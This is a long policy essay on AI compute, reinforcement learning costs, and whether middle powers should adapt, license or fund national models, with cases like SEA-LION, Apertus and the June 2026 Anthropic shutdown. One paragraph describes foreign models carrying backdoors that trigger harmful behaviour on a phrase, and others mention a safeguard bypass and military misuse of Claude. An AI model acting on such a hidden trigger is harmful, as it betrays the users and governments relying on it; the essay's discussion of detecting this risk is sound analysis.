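Developers once used most of their training compute for pretraining. In an October 2026 article reprinted by Hindustan Times, The Economist wrote that American firms use more than half of their computing resources for RL-related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. It gave no source for these figures and did not define "RL-related", so the figures are best treated as a rough guide.

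The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from more RL and other work after pretraining. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta, was working mostly on RL by February 2026.

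RL takes so much compute because the model has to produce its own training material, and each attempt yields little information. Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5, makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, each 50,000 tokens long. Writing the attempts takes about two operations per parameter and token, and training on them takes about six more:

8 × 40 × 10⁹ × 16 × 50,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

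The model gets 16 scores from this compute. The same compute would cover about a million tokens of pretraining, and the model would learn something from predicting each one. Developers still use RL because it can teach skills that they can't find in existing text.

A leader has no stronger model to learn these skills from, so it has to develop them through trial and error. A follower can avoid some of this work by training on the leader's outputs. But Epoch AI, drawing on the researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

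When RL took a twentieth of a company's compute, the company could expand RL tenfold by moving chips from other work. Now that RL takes over half, the company can't double it without getting more chips. A follower that started RL late may still have room to shift its compute, but after that its RL can grow only as fast as its supply of chips.

Yet a large lead in RL compute may give only a modest lead in capability. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay that relies mainly on results from OpenAI's models, finds that RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking compute to produce the same gain. It also cites estimates that a thousandfold increase in thinking compute is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. Together, these figures imply that RL compute must grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, so a tenfold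 lead in RL would be worth only about a 2.2-fold lead in pretraining.

If that is right, RL makes advancing the frontier very expensive without putting the leader far ahead, so a larger RL budget doesn't necessarily support the view that compute decides who leads. The estimate is rough, and better training problems or methods could change it.

### When AI does the research

Until recently, a small developer could partly make up for its lack of chips by hiring excellent researchers. That may become harder as AI systems take over more of the research, because a company with more compute can run more of them. The leaders can also use their best models before releasing them. If those models help build better ones, which then help build the next, the capability gap could widen even if the ratio of the leaders' compute to their rivals' stayed the same. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains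 from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

Since then, OpenAI's use of these tools has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long.

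In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, of Epoch AI, took the growth in the OpenAI data as some evidence that researchers find the tools valuable, but not as strong evidence that self-reinforcing progress would take off within six months. The data cover only OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and researchers may simply have moved to it from ChatGPT. Spending also measures how much researchers use the tools, not how much faster the research goes.

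Followers can also use AI in their research, including open-weight models and any closed models they can access. This gives them some of the benefit, but they still need chips to test the ideas their AI systems produce. According to The Economist, some researchers at Chinese labs worry about this and suggest that AI systems that build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that developers relying on distillation will not have.

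### Cheap successes and expensive failures

DeepSeek's R1 is the hardest case for this view. It came close to o1 on at least some benchmarks and, if Epoch AI's estimates are right, did so with a tenth of the training compute, a gap that followers can't make up according to this view. But the estimate for o1 is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute after pretraining.

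Timing explains part of the difference. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months before DeepSeek released V3, the model on which R1 is based. If better algorithms raise effective compute 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, seven months of progress would account for a factor of about 1.8. DeepSeek's engineering, anything it learned from other developers' models and errors in the estimates would account for the remaining factor of about 5.5.

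Epoch AI treats reasoning models as a possible exception, but points out that OpenAI invented them. DeepSeek also reached a level that OpenAI had already passed, since OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before DeepSeek published R1 in full.

Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND gave another reply in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, published in April 2025. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but thought the American advantage in compute would still matter. He argues that a company with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many or sell them as widely. This is a sensible point about who can serve the most users and run the most projects, but accepting it means giving up the claim that compute decides who has the best model.

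This view also doesn't easily explain expensive failures. Epoch AI acknowledges that the best models are not always those trained with the most compute, and thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) judges that three of the five companies that have been able to spend the billions a cutting-edge model requires, including Meta and xAI, have little to show for it. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab had access to more than 80% as much compute as Anthropic, so a shortage of chips can hardly explain why it fell behind.

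These cases show that compute alone is not enough to lead, though a company may still need it. Epoch AI adds that a developer's total compute matters more than the size of one training run. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that countries' chips are divided among many companies, and puts DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely 1%. It argues that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips in one project better than the United States did.

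The view becomes hard to disprove when its supporters can attribute any success with little compute to copying and any failure with a lot of compute to bad management. The clearest evidence against it would be a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute reaching an important new capability first, which neither R1 nor the other reproductions did.

New American restrictions may be another test of this view. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot trains its models on rented compute, much of it abroad. The company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of its overseas access, according to the Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model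 development*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects such limits to greatly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models, as quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

A long delay at Moonshot would support the view that compute is the main constraint, and an early release would count against it. But in recent months American companies have made it harder to train on their models' outputs, which has already helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5. If the next Chinese models are late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay is due to the loss of chips.

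## The view that followers should adapt or license models instead of building them

If staying at the frontier depends on compute, a developer with little of it can still start from a model that someone else has trained. Supporters of this approach argue that most users only need a capable model that suits their language, law or industry, not the best one, and that adapting a model is cheap once another company has paid to train it.

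The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, adapted the Apertus model to translate confidential documents and got better translations than Meta's Llama Scout produced, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a review by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the canton had one narrow task and did not have to train the base model.

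The British government turned down a proposal for a state-built model, known as BritGPT, in 2023. A former member of its Foundation Model Taskforce recalls in *Against Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay, that "we decided that BritGPT was not a good use of taxpayer money". The author still sympathises with the usual argument that countries other than the United States and China lack the compute, talent and capital to compete. But the essay sets out the best case for building models and raises most of the serious objections to relying on other people's.

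### How to adapt a model

Developers adapt models in two main ways. Continued pretraining gives the model more raw text to learn from, such as news and books in Tamil. Fine-tuning trains it on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, usually a request paired with a good answer. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has used both for SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages.

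Developers who adapt a model start by choosing one and checking its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the tokenizer breaks Burmese words into many fragments, Burmese sentences take more tokens and cost more to process. The developer can add missing words to the vocabulary or train a new tokenizer, but a new tokenizer requires pretraining the model again from the start. AI Singapore chose Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, for one version of SEA-LION and found that Gemma's tokenizer needed no changes, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*.

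The team then collects text, removes duplicates and filters out poor or toxic passages. AI Singapore found that Gemma had probably already been trained on the good public text in widely used languages, so new text helped more than repeated text.

Continued pretraining is pretraining that starts from a trained model's parameters instead of random ones. It changes them in small steps to preserve what the model has already learned, and developers also mix in material similar to the original training data. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, describe testing several mixtures in trial runs of 10 billion tokens each. They chose 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code, and trained on 200 billion tokens.

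Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, still lost some of its earlier ability after continued pretraining. Its score on a test of following English instructions fell from 77 to about 59.

Fine-tuning repaired much of the damage. The team first trained the model on about 9.5 million pairs of requests and answers, mostly in English, on reasoning, math and code. It then used another 7.3 million pairs, including 5 million that larger Gemma and Qwen models had written in Southeast Asian languages. Next, the team used preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request and makes the better one more likely. Finally, it combined the parameters of several versions of the model, and included Meta's original to bring back lost skills. The finished model scored 80 on the English instruction test.

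Ng and colleagues adapted a small Gemma model in a similar way. The table gives average scores before and after.

| Model | Southeast Asian tests | Tamil only | English tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.5 | 15.4 | 27.9 |
| SEA-LION version | 61.8 | 43.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.3 | 52.3 | 28.9 |
| SEA-LION version | 69.4 | 58.8 | 35.4 |

Llama, the weaker base, gained more on the Southeast Asian tests, and Gemma gained more on the English ones. The Gemma version scored higher on every measure, so the choice of base matters a good deal. AI Singapore also runs SEA-HELM, the Southeast Asian benchmark, so it was evaluating its own models.

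Much of the gain came from the stages that used less compute. Continued pretraining of the Llama version took six days on 64 chips, or about 9,200 chip-hours, and added 6 points on the Southeast Asian tests compared with Meta's base model. The two rounds of fine-tuning added roughly 8 and 9 points, and everything after continued pretraining took 1,024 chip-hours. However, the team did not report results for a version that skipped continued pretraining, and fine-tuning might have achieved less without it.

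### What adapting saves

By the six-operations rule, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion further tokens takes

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP

Training a model of that size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, as the Swiss did with Apertus, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 150 times as much.

AI Singapore adapted a model this large, Llama 3.1 70B, by training it on 200 billion more tokens. This took 64 chips for 200 hours and then 128 chips for 495 hours, according to AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B*. That is about 76,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $150,000 at $2 an hour. AI Singapore's *Llama3.1 70B CPT SEA-LIONv3 Instruct* reports another 3,200 chip-hours for fine-tuning on a single eight-chip machine, or about $6,400. Apertus needed roughly 8.8 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $18 million at the same price.

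These figures leave out trial runs, data work and salaries, which can easily cost more than the run itself. For example, Singapore's SEA-LION received S$70 million, about US$55 million, according to the Reuters story in Nation Thailand, *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). That sum pays for a national programme with two model families, as Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, explained in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, but even half of it would pay for the 70B run more than 150 times.

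Many governments could find $18 million, so the better argument for adapting is the quality of the base model. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). By the same rule, that took 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the larger Apertus model required. AI Singapore added about 100 billion tokens, one for every 360 that Alibaba had used, and also benefited from whatever experiments Alibaba had done beforehand. Unlike a published technique, which provides only know-how, an open-weight model also gives followers the results of compute that someone else has already paid for.

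### How SEA-LION changed its mind

AI Singapore built the first SEA-LION model from scratch in 2023 instead of adapting an existing one. It did so partly because Meta had not disclosed the data behind Llama 2, and the team wanted a model that users could adopt without copyright risk. Computer Weekly also reported that Southeast Asian content made up 13% of SEA-LION's training data, compared with 0.5% of Llama 2's.

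Later versions were built on Llama and Gemma, which gave the team a stronger model but took away some of that control over the data. In October 2025 the team released a version built on Qwen. The project did not tie itself to one supplier, though TechNode described the release as a switch from Meta to Alibaba. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4*, the list of models in that generation, also includes versions built on Gemma and Apertus.

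The team released version 4.5, built on Qwen and Gemma models, in May 2026, according to team member Montalan (2026). For the Qwen version, it skipped continued pretraining and used only merging and distillation from a larger Qwen model, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. Over two and a half years, the project moved from building a whole model to lightly adapting someone else's, presumably because the base models had become much better at the region's languages.

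Tan conceded that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards". Leslie Teo, who leads the project, sees other value in it for Singapore. In *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它*, an August 2026 article by 何 in a Taiwanese business magazine, Teo says sovereignty comes down to having a choice. The team has trained a model from scratch and could do so again in the worst case, so it can say "thank you, goodbye" to a supplier that asks too much. Teo also thinks the SEA-HELM benchmark pushes foreign companies to improve their models for the region, since they want to do well on it. If so, a benchmark may be among the cheapest ways for a small country to influence models it could never afford to train.

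### Which models countries build on

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the most detailed count of national AI projects. It covers projects outside the United States and China that have material government support and an explicit national purpose. When a model project's budget is public, the index includes the project only if the government contributed at least $250,000. It leaves out governments that only buy access to a commercial model, so it can't show how many chose to license.

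By June 2026 the index held 184 projects, about 63 of them involving models, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Only 25 of the model projects named a base, and Meta's Llama appeared in 14 of those. Another 21 projects were training models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. (In South Korea, people have argued over which models deserve that description.)

In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), Pablo Chavez, one of the index's creators, traced how projects' choice of base model changed, using data up to January. Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 disclosed uses of a base model, followed by Mistral with 7, Gemma with 6 and Qwen with 5. Countries such as Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland had built on Mistral, but no new project had chosen it since February 2025, even though European governments talked a lot about independence that year. Several of those governments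 were training their own models instead.

Qwen gained one new project in each quarter of 2025: two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates. Chavez also counts Singapore as a Qwen user from 2023, but Singapore's SEA-LION began that year and had no Qwen version until about two years later. With that date corrected, Qwen's whole rise took place in 2025.

By mid-2026 Egypt was also using Qwen, and Kazakhstan had built a model with help from another Chinese company, 01.AI. CNAS found that American companies still supplied three-fifths of the foreign base models. So few projects name their base model that the choices of three or four could change these shares noticeably.

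### What a licence buys

A developer that downloads an open-weight model can run its copy offline, and the supplier can't switch it off. But the supplier sets the licence terms, which may require attribution or forbid commercial use, and decides whether to release the next version.

With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the supplier runs or approves, and the customer pays to send it requests. The customer gets a stronger model and needs no chips of its own. But the supplier can raise the price, limit use, retire the model or end the service.

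OpenAI sells governments a version of this approach through its OpenAI for Countries programme. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a July brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 18 such initiatives under way. Partner countries get ChatGPT adapted to local needs, can often keep their data at home and sometimes get a data centre able to run OpenAI's models. But they can't inspect or modify the underlying model. OpenAI also decided on its own to shelve Stargate UK, its planned computing project in Britain.

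Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel companies based in the United States to hand over data they store abroad, so a country that keeps its data at home with an American provider may still have that data disclosed. Chatham House reports that worry about this is pushing countries towards open models and domestic computing. Cloud companies have responded by letting customers hold the encryption keys, handing operations to local partners or installing systems with no outside connection. These arrangements give customers more control, but the technology still comes from an American company.

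Meinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern among smaller companies that sell "sovereign" AI. Most rely on foreign technology, such as Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud or another lab's model. They mainly offer local operation under local law. The brief recommends that governments accept some dependence, spread it over several suppliers and use open models where they can. Its survey was selective, and HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, all discussed in the brief. But its main finding is unflattering to those companies, and CNAS's separate count also shows heavy reliance on American suppliers.

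### When access became selective

Until recently, anyone willing to pay could usually use the best model a company sold. In 2026, companies began restricting access to some of their strongest models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak gave chosen organisations managed access to models with powerful hacking abilities, and OpenAI placed similar restrictions on GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model.

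Safety was the companies' main reason, but *Against Comparative Advantage* points to two others. Companies want to stop rivals from distilling their models, so Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, research organisations and start-ups. The American government can also use access to models in diplomacy. According to press reports cited in the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

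This weakens the case for licensing more than the case for adapting. A country that planned to rent the best model may find that it can't, or that only some of its companies can. Suppliers can also discriminate less visibly, for instance by giving some customers slower service or lower usage limits.

### What could go wrong with borrowed models

Open-weight models carry a similar risk, because suppliers may stop releasing them. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed after safety reviews, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said it was unsuitable for open release in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities. Alibaba also kept two recent Qwen models closed. Companies that have spent billions on a model also have a commercial reason to keep it closed, because it is hard to earn the money back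 once others can run the model for free.

Countries can keep using the weights they already have, and other suppliers remain. Alibaba was still releasing some mid-sized models in 2026, including the one AI Singapore used in May. But an old base model falls further behind every month, and building from scratch, as Teo threatened to do, would take far more chips than adapting does. National projects may fill part of the gap. Chavez found that, of the 50 model projects in the index in January, 43 had released their weights in some form or promised to. Ticino and Singapore could both adapt Apertus only because the Swiss had paid to build it, so adapting can't be the right policy for everyone.

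A foreign model may also contain a backdoor. Its developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could have trained it to act normally until a certain phrase or situation triggers harmful behaviour. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that researchers have made progress in finding backdoors but haven't solved the problem, and argues that relying on Chinese models is riskiest where security matters most. Running the model offline limits what it can leak, and comparing models from several suppliers may expose odd behaviour, but neither proves a model safe. Customers of a hosted model face the same risk and can't examine its parameters at all.

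A developer that adapts a model also takes on ordinary safety work. AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned its Qwen-based model for safety and leaves that work to its users.

Open models trail the best closed ones. For example, Google's open Gemma 4 is weaker than its closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company has little reason to give away a model that competes with its own product. The leaders can also buy exclusive rights to good reinforcement learning tasks and learn from how customers use their models.

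How much this matters depends on the work. An older model is good enough for a translation office if the translations are good, but not for a bank defending itself against attackers who have a better model. For uses like the bank's, the essay would still put access to American frontier models first, with a state-built model as a fallback if that access fails.

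## The view that the state should pay for national models

Advocates of national models want a country to have a fallback if it loses access to the best models, and more bargaining power while it still has access. *Against Comparative Advantage* makes this case for "middle powers" such as Germany and Japan, which are rich but far behind the United States and China in AI. Few advocates expect national models to beat the American ones.

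The essay appeared in a newsletter whose author signs only as Dylan. In its first post, *Challenges to Chokepoints*, he describes himself as a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. The only scholar in the Kennedy Trust's *Introducing our Kennedy Scholars for 2025-26* who matches that description is Dylan Rogers, a member of the team that set up the institute. The essay is undated but was online by mid-June 2026. Rogers probably wrote it before 12 June, since he doesn't mention what the American government did that day.

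### The argument, step by step

Rogers treats AI models as infrastructure, like electricity, because so many other activities depend on them. A decent model is enough for most of these activities. But in national security, and in markets where a small lead keeps growing, a country whose rivals have better models will lose. Rogers concludes that middle powers need access to frontier models.

Middle powers could buy access to AI models from American companies, but the companies or their government may restrict it, and no middle power can force them to provide it. They could also use open-weight models, but developers may stop releasing them, and Rogers considers Chinese ones too risky for sensitive work. On this view, a middle power should therefore build its own models. Its lab would try to improve on the best open-weight models and provide an "always-on fallback".

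One objection to this argument is that if small differences in capability decide conflicts and markets, a country whose fallback model trails the frontier will still lose, and if they don't, an existing open-weight model may be good enough. The best answer is that a country that has lost access to the frontier can only choose between its own model and models it can download, so its own only has to be better than those.

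So the premise about open-weight models matters most. A country that runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own servers already has a fallback close to the frontier on popular benchmarks, and few national projects could improve on it. If the country rules out Chinese models, the remaining open-weight models are weaker and easier to beat. The case for a national model therefore depends heavily on how much a country distrusts Chinese models and on whether developers elsewhere keep releasing theirs.

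### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff, so the company switched both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing the safeguards on Fable, which had been available for three days, but the company considered the bypass minor.

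The European Union had gained access to Mythos only that month, after weeks of negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models*. A European Commission spokesman said the episode reinforced "Europe's need for technological sovereignty". Baroness Kidron asked in Britain's House of Lords whether dependence on American companies had become a critical national security weakness, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

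The US government first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported.

The order showed that the American government can cut off its allies' access to a frontier model overnight. But Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working, so for those 19 days a second American supplier was probably a better fallback than any national model. A national model would be more useful in a longer shutdown that affected several suppliers at once, and the request to OpenAI makes such a shutdown easier to imagine.

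### A fallback as a bargaining tool

A national model could be worth paying for even if the country never has to rely on it. Suppose access to an American model is worth $10 billion a year to a country, and the best open-weight model is worth $4 billion. The American supplier and its government can demand up to $6 billion a year, in higher prices or political concessions, before the country would be better off switching to the open-weight model. If the country has a national model worth $6 billion a year, they can demand only $4 billion. The national model saves the country up to $2 billion a year, minus its own cost, while people keep using the American one. It saves nothing if open-weight models reach the same level anyway.

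Other governments hope to secure access by controlling something the AI leaders need. Rogers tested this idea by studying the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. He interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their negotiations from 2022 to 2024 over selling ASML's older machines to China. None of the American officials said fear of Dutch retaliation had made them hold back. ASML relies on American technology, including a light source made in San Diego, so a dispute would probably have hurt the Netherlands more than the United States.

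Rogers concludes that control of such a product gives a country leverage only if the leading power can't easily replace the product, the leading power would lose more than the country withholding it, and that country can withstand retaliation. A fallback model makes the last condition easier to meet. But Rogers points out that countries that build their own AI still depend on foreign hardware and maintenance. A country could keep running a finished model on the chips it already has, but it would need new chips for the model's successor.

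*The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, suggests that middle powers should first pool the products they control and use them together to demand access. This would make it harder to pressure them one at a time, but they would have to agree in advance on when to act. They have had trouble agreeing on smaller commitments. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that France at first opposed the EU's joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains.

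### The steel precedent

The title of Rogers's essay refers to the principle that a country does best by specialising in what it can produce relatively cheaply and importing the rest. In 1969 the World Bank applied this principle when it advised South Korea to concentrate on machinery instead of building the large steel mill it wanted. Korea lacked iron ore and capital, and its home market was small. Japan, the largest market nearby, already had the world's most efficient steelmaker, as The Korea Times (2010) recounts. The US Export-Import Bank then refused to lend money for the mill.

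Korea built the steel mill anyway, through the Pohang Iron and Steel Company (POSCO). Japan provided grants and loans under the 1965 agreement that normalised relations between the two countries, and Nippon Steel gave technical help, according to the Wilson Center's *Park Tae Joon*. By 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world, and by 1985 its production costs were lower than Nippon Steel's. New plants in the mid-1990s made it the second-largest steelmaker, The Korea Times (2011) reported.

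The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron had already explained why a state might have to lead such a project. He argued that the later a country industrialises, the more capital it needs at once, because plants have grown larger. British factory owners could often start with their own savings, German industry relied on big banks, and in Russia only the state could raise enough money. But latecomers could also adopt the newest technology without paying to develop it. AI developers that are trying to catch up are in a similar position, since they can acquire know-how cheaply while the cost of competing keeps rising.

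The infant-industry argument gives a different reason for state support. A new producer has high costs at first and lowers them through practice. Private investors may refuse to cover the early losses, partly because trained workers can leave and take their skills to a rival. The state can cover the losses instead, but economists since John Stuart Mill have argued that it should do so only if the industry will eventually survive without help and the later gains will exceed the cost of the help.

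POSCO passed that test, but it would be harder for a national AI model to pass. Korea could get steel technology from the leading producer, and Japan had political reasons to provide it. Some Japanese leaders believed that peace in the region depended on economic development, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Empire of steel*. The leading AI companies don't sell their best methods or their models' parameters. Followers can still learn a great deal from open-weight developers, which reduces this difference.

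Steel was also a mature industry. In *Asia's Next Giant*, Amsden (1992) saw potential for latecomers in such industries and noted that American companies' research in them was further below the national average than that of Japanese or Korean companies. In AI, by contrast, the leaders spend more on research every year.

The most damaging difference is that models become outdated quickly, while a steel mill can compete for decades. If the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the rate given by Gundlach and colleagues, a national model trained with a tenth of the leader's effective compute will have a 140th as much as the leader's newest model a year later. The engineers' skills, the data and the computers last longer than the model, but the state has to keep paying for new training, so it is hard to see when the industry would stop needing help.

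POSCO is also a famous success, but other countries' steel projects went badly. Nigeria began building a state steelworks at Ajaokuta around 1980, and its blast furnace had still not made any iron four decades later.

Rogers's argument doesn't require national models to repeat POSCO's success, because a fallback is more like insurance, which a country pays for every year and hopes never to use. But POSCO became profitable in its own right, so its success shows only that experts can be wrong about what a country is able to build, not that the insurance is worth its price.

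### How public money can enter

A government can support a model in several ways, which differ in who pays if the project fails and how much say the state gets.

| Form | What the state provides | Who bears the loss if the project fails | What the state controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer time | Use of a public machine | The state loses the time but keeps the machine; the developer loses its other costs | Who uses the machine, and on what terms |
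| Grant | Money the developer need not repay | Mostly the state | Whatever conditions it attaches |
| Matched funding | Money in proportion to private investment | The state and the investors | Conditions on its share; investors also influence the project |
| Equity | Money in return for part of the company | The state and the other shareholders | Votes, and a claim on future profits |
| Purchase contract | Payment for a product or service | The developer, if the state pays on delivery | What the product must do |

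Suppose a model costs €100 million and turns out to be useless. If the state funded it with a full grant, the state loses the whole sum. If the state matched private money equally, it and the investors lose €50 million each. If the state promised to pay only for a working model, the developer bears the whole loss. That last arrangement protects taxpayers, but a small company may not be able to raise €100 million in advance, so the contract may go to a company that needed less help.

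Computer time covers the largest cost of building a model but doesn't pay the researchers. Grants suit universities and other developers that give their models away and have no sales revenue to repay an investor. An equity stake could help a government keep a company from moving abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer, if the stake is large enough or carries special rights.

Britain uses purchase contracts and equity. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* describes a £180 million scheme that makes the government an early customer of small AI companies, which keep the intellectual property they create. The government takes on more risk than it would by buying finished products, because the companies are still developing theirs. Under the first two contracts, announced in December 2026, Arondite gets £3.1 million for software that lets the armed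 forces switch between models from many suppliers, and Doubleword gets £2 million to run open-weight models on British infrastructure for the government. Neither contract pays for a new model. Being able to switch models costs far less than training one and protects against the loss of any single supplier.

### The defence argument

Armed forces have stronger reasons than most users to want a model they control. They keep secret data on isolated networks, which a model hosted on a company's ordinary servers can't reach. They also need the model to keep working in a crisis, even if the supplier's government opposes their actions. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, adds in *Import Imperatives* that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts "a security deficit it cannot afford".

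The supplier may also object to how its models are used. Bove reported that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Defense Department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A foreign military can hardly count on cooperation from a company that can refuse its own government.

But a military can solve the problems of isolation and withdrawal with any model whose parameters it holds, including a foreign one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how people abused its Claude models, unintentionally illustrates this. One user had Claude help design a mass surveillance platform, but the finished platform ran on local computers with local models. Banning the user's account stopped the design work but did not affect the platform.

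With a model trained at home, the military can also know what data went into it, which makes a hidden backdoor less likely, and has access to engineers who can build the next version. These advantages also matter less if the country can find a foreign model it trusts.

### Chinese military researchers and Claude

Although China has strong models of its own and Anthropic doesn't allow customers there to use Claude, Anthropic found people linked to the Chinese military using it. One used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and at one point changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account data linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army. Another used Claude to draft a specification for an anti-torpedo system and a proposal of more than 200 pages.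 Anthropic believes this user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the navy, but could not identify the manufacturer. Anthropic banned both users.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* speculates that Claude was better or more convenient for this work than Chinese models. If so, a country can pay for good national models and its defence researchers may still use a foreign one. But the bans illustrate the advocates' point, since both users lost a tool they relied on.

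The cases are much weaker evidence of how good Chinese models are, or how widely the Chinese military uses them. Anthropic can see who uses Claude but not who uses a domestic model instead, and it chose to publish its most notable cases. The researcher who worked on air defences also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic doesn't identify that model, but the researcher may have been using Claude for development and a local model for work that had to stay inside the network.

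Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares Claude models directly with Moonshot's Kimi K3. In one test, the models estimated where people lived from a week of their social media posts. Kimi K3 was typically off by 26 kilometres, and the best Claude model by 20. In another, the models wrote guidance software for a simulated drone. The drone hit its target in 20% of launches with Claude Opus 5's software and in 1.6% with Kimi K3's. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and designed the tests itself. Even so, the results suggest that a fallback model could be nearly as good as the frontier for some military tasks and close to useless for others.

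### Objections and replies

One objection is that governments are spending too little to make a difference. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht dismisses the EU's efforts as "massively underfunded subsidies" for research that will produce results too late. Leicht would prefer a group of allied democracies to build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years, according to an interview with Reed. That is $125 billion a year, whereas the five largest American cloud companies expect to invest $600–700 billion in 2026, according to CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download*, though not all of it goes to training models.

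Advocates can reply that Leicht's estimate is the cost of a place at the frontier, and that a fallback costs much less. But a fallback is useful only if it is better than the models the country could download for free. Apertus was well behind the best open-weight models, and a government could easily spend fifty times what Apertus's training run cost and still not have a model better than the free ones.

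Countries could share the cost. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends this, among other strategies. Rogers would start with separate national labs and perhaps merge them later, because it is hard to agree on who pays and who benefits. Separate labs would be quicker to organise, but until they merged, each country would pay for many of the same experiments.

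Critics also worry that politicians will choose the wrong companies. A government may favour a company because of its connections or where it would create jobs, and may be reluctant to drop it after calling it a national champion. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj warns that founders may start their companies elsewhere if governments force successful companies to serve as instruments of economic security.

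Matched funding gives some protection, because private investors also have to risk their own money. Rogers wants large domestic companies to back national labs, as SoftBank, Sony and Honda do in Japan. These companies would use the models, so they would have reason to complain about bad ones. South Korea tied much of its industrial support to exports, which gave it an outside test of whether a company was improving. A developer that sells its national model mainly to its own government doesn't face that test.

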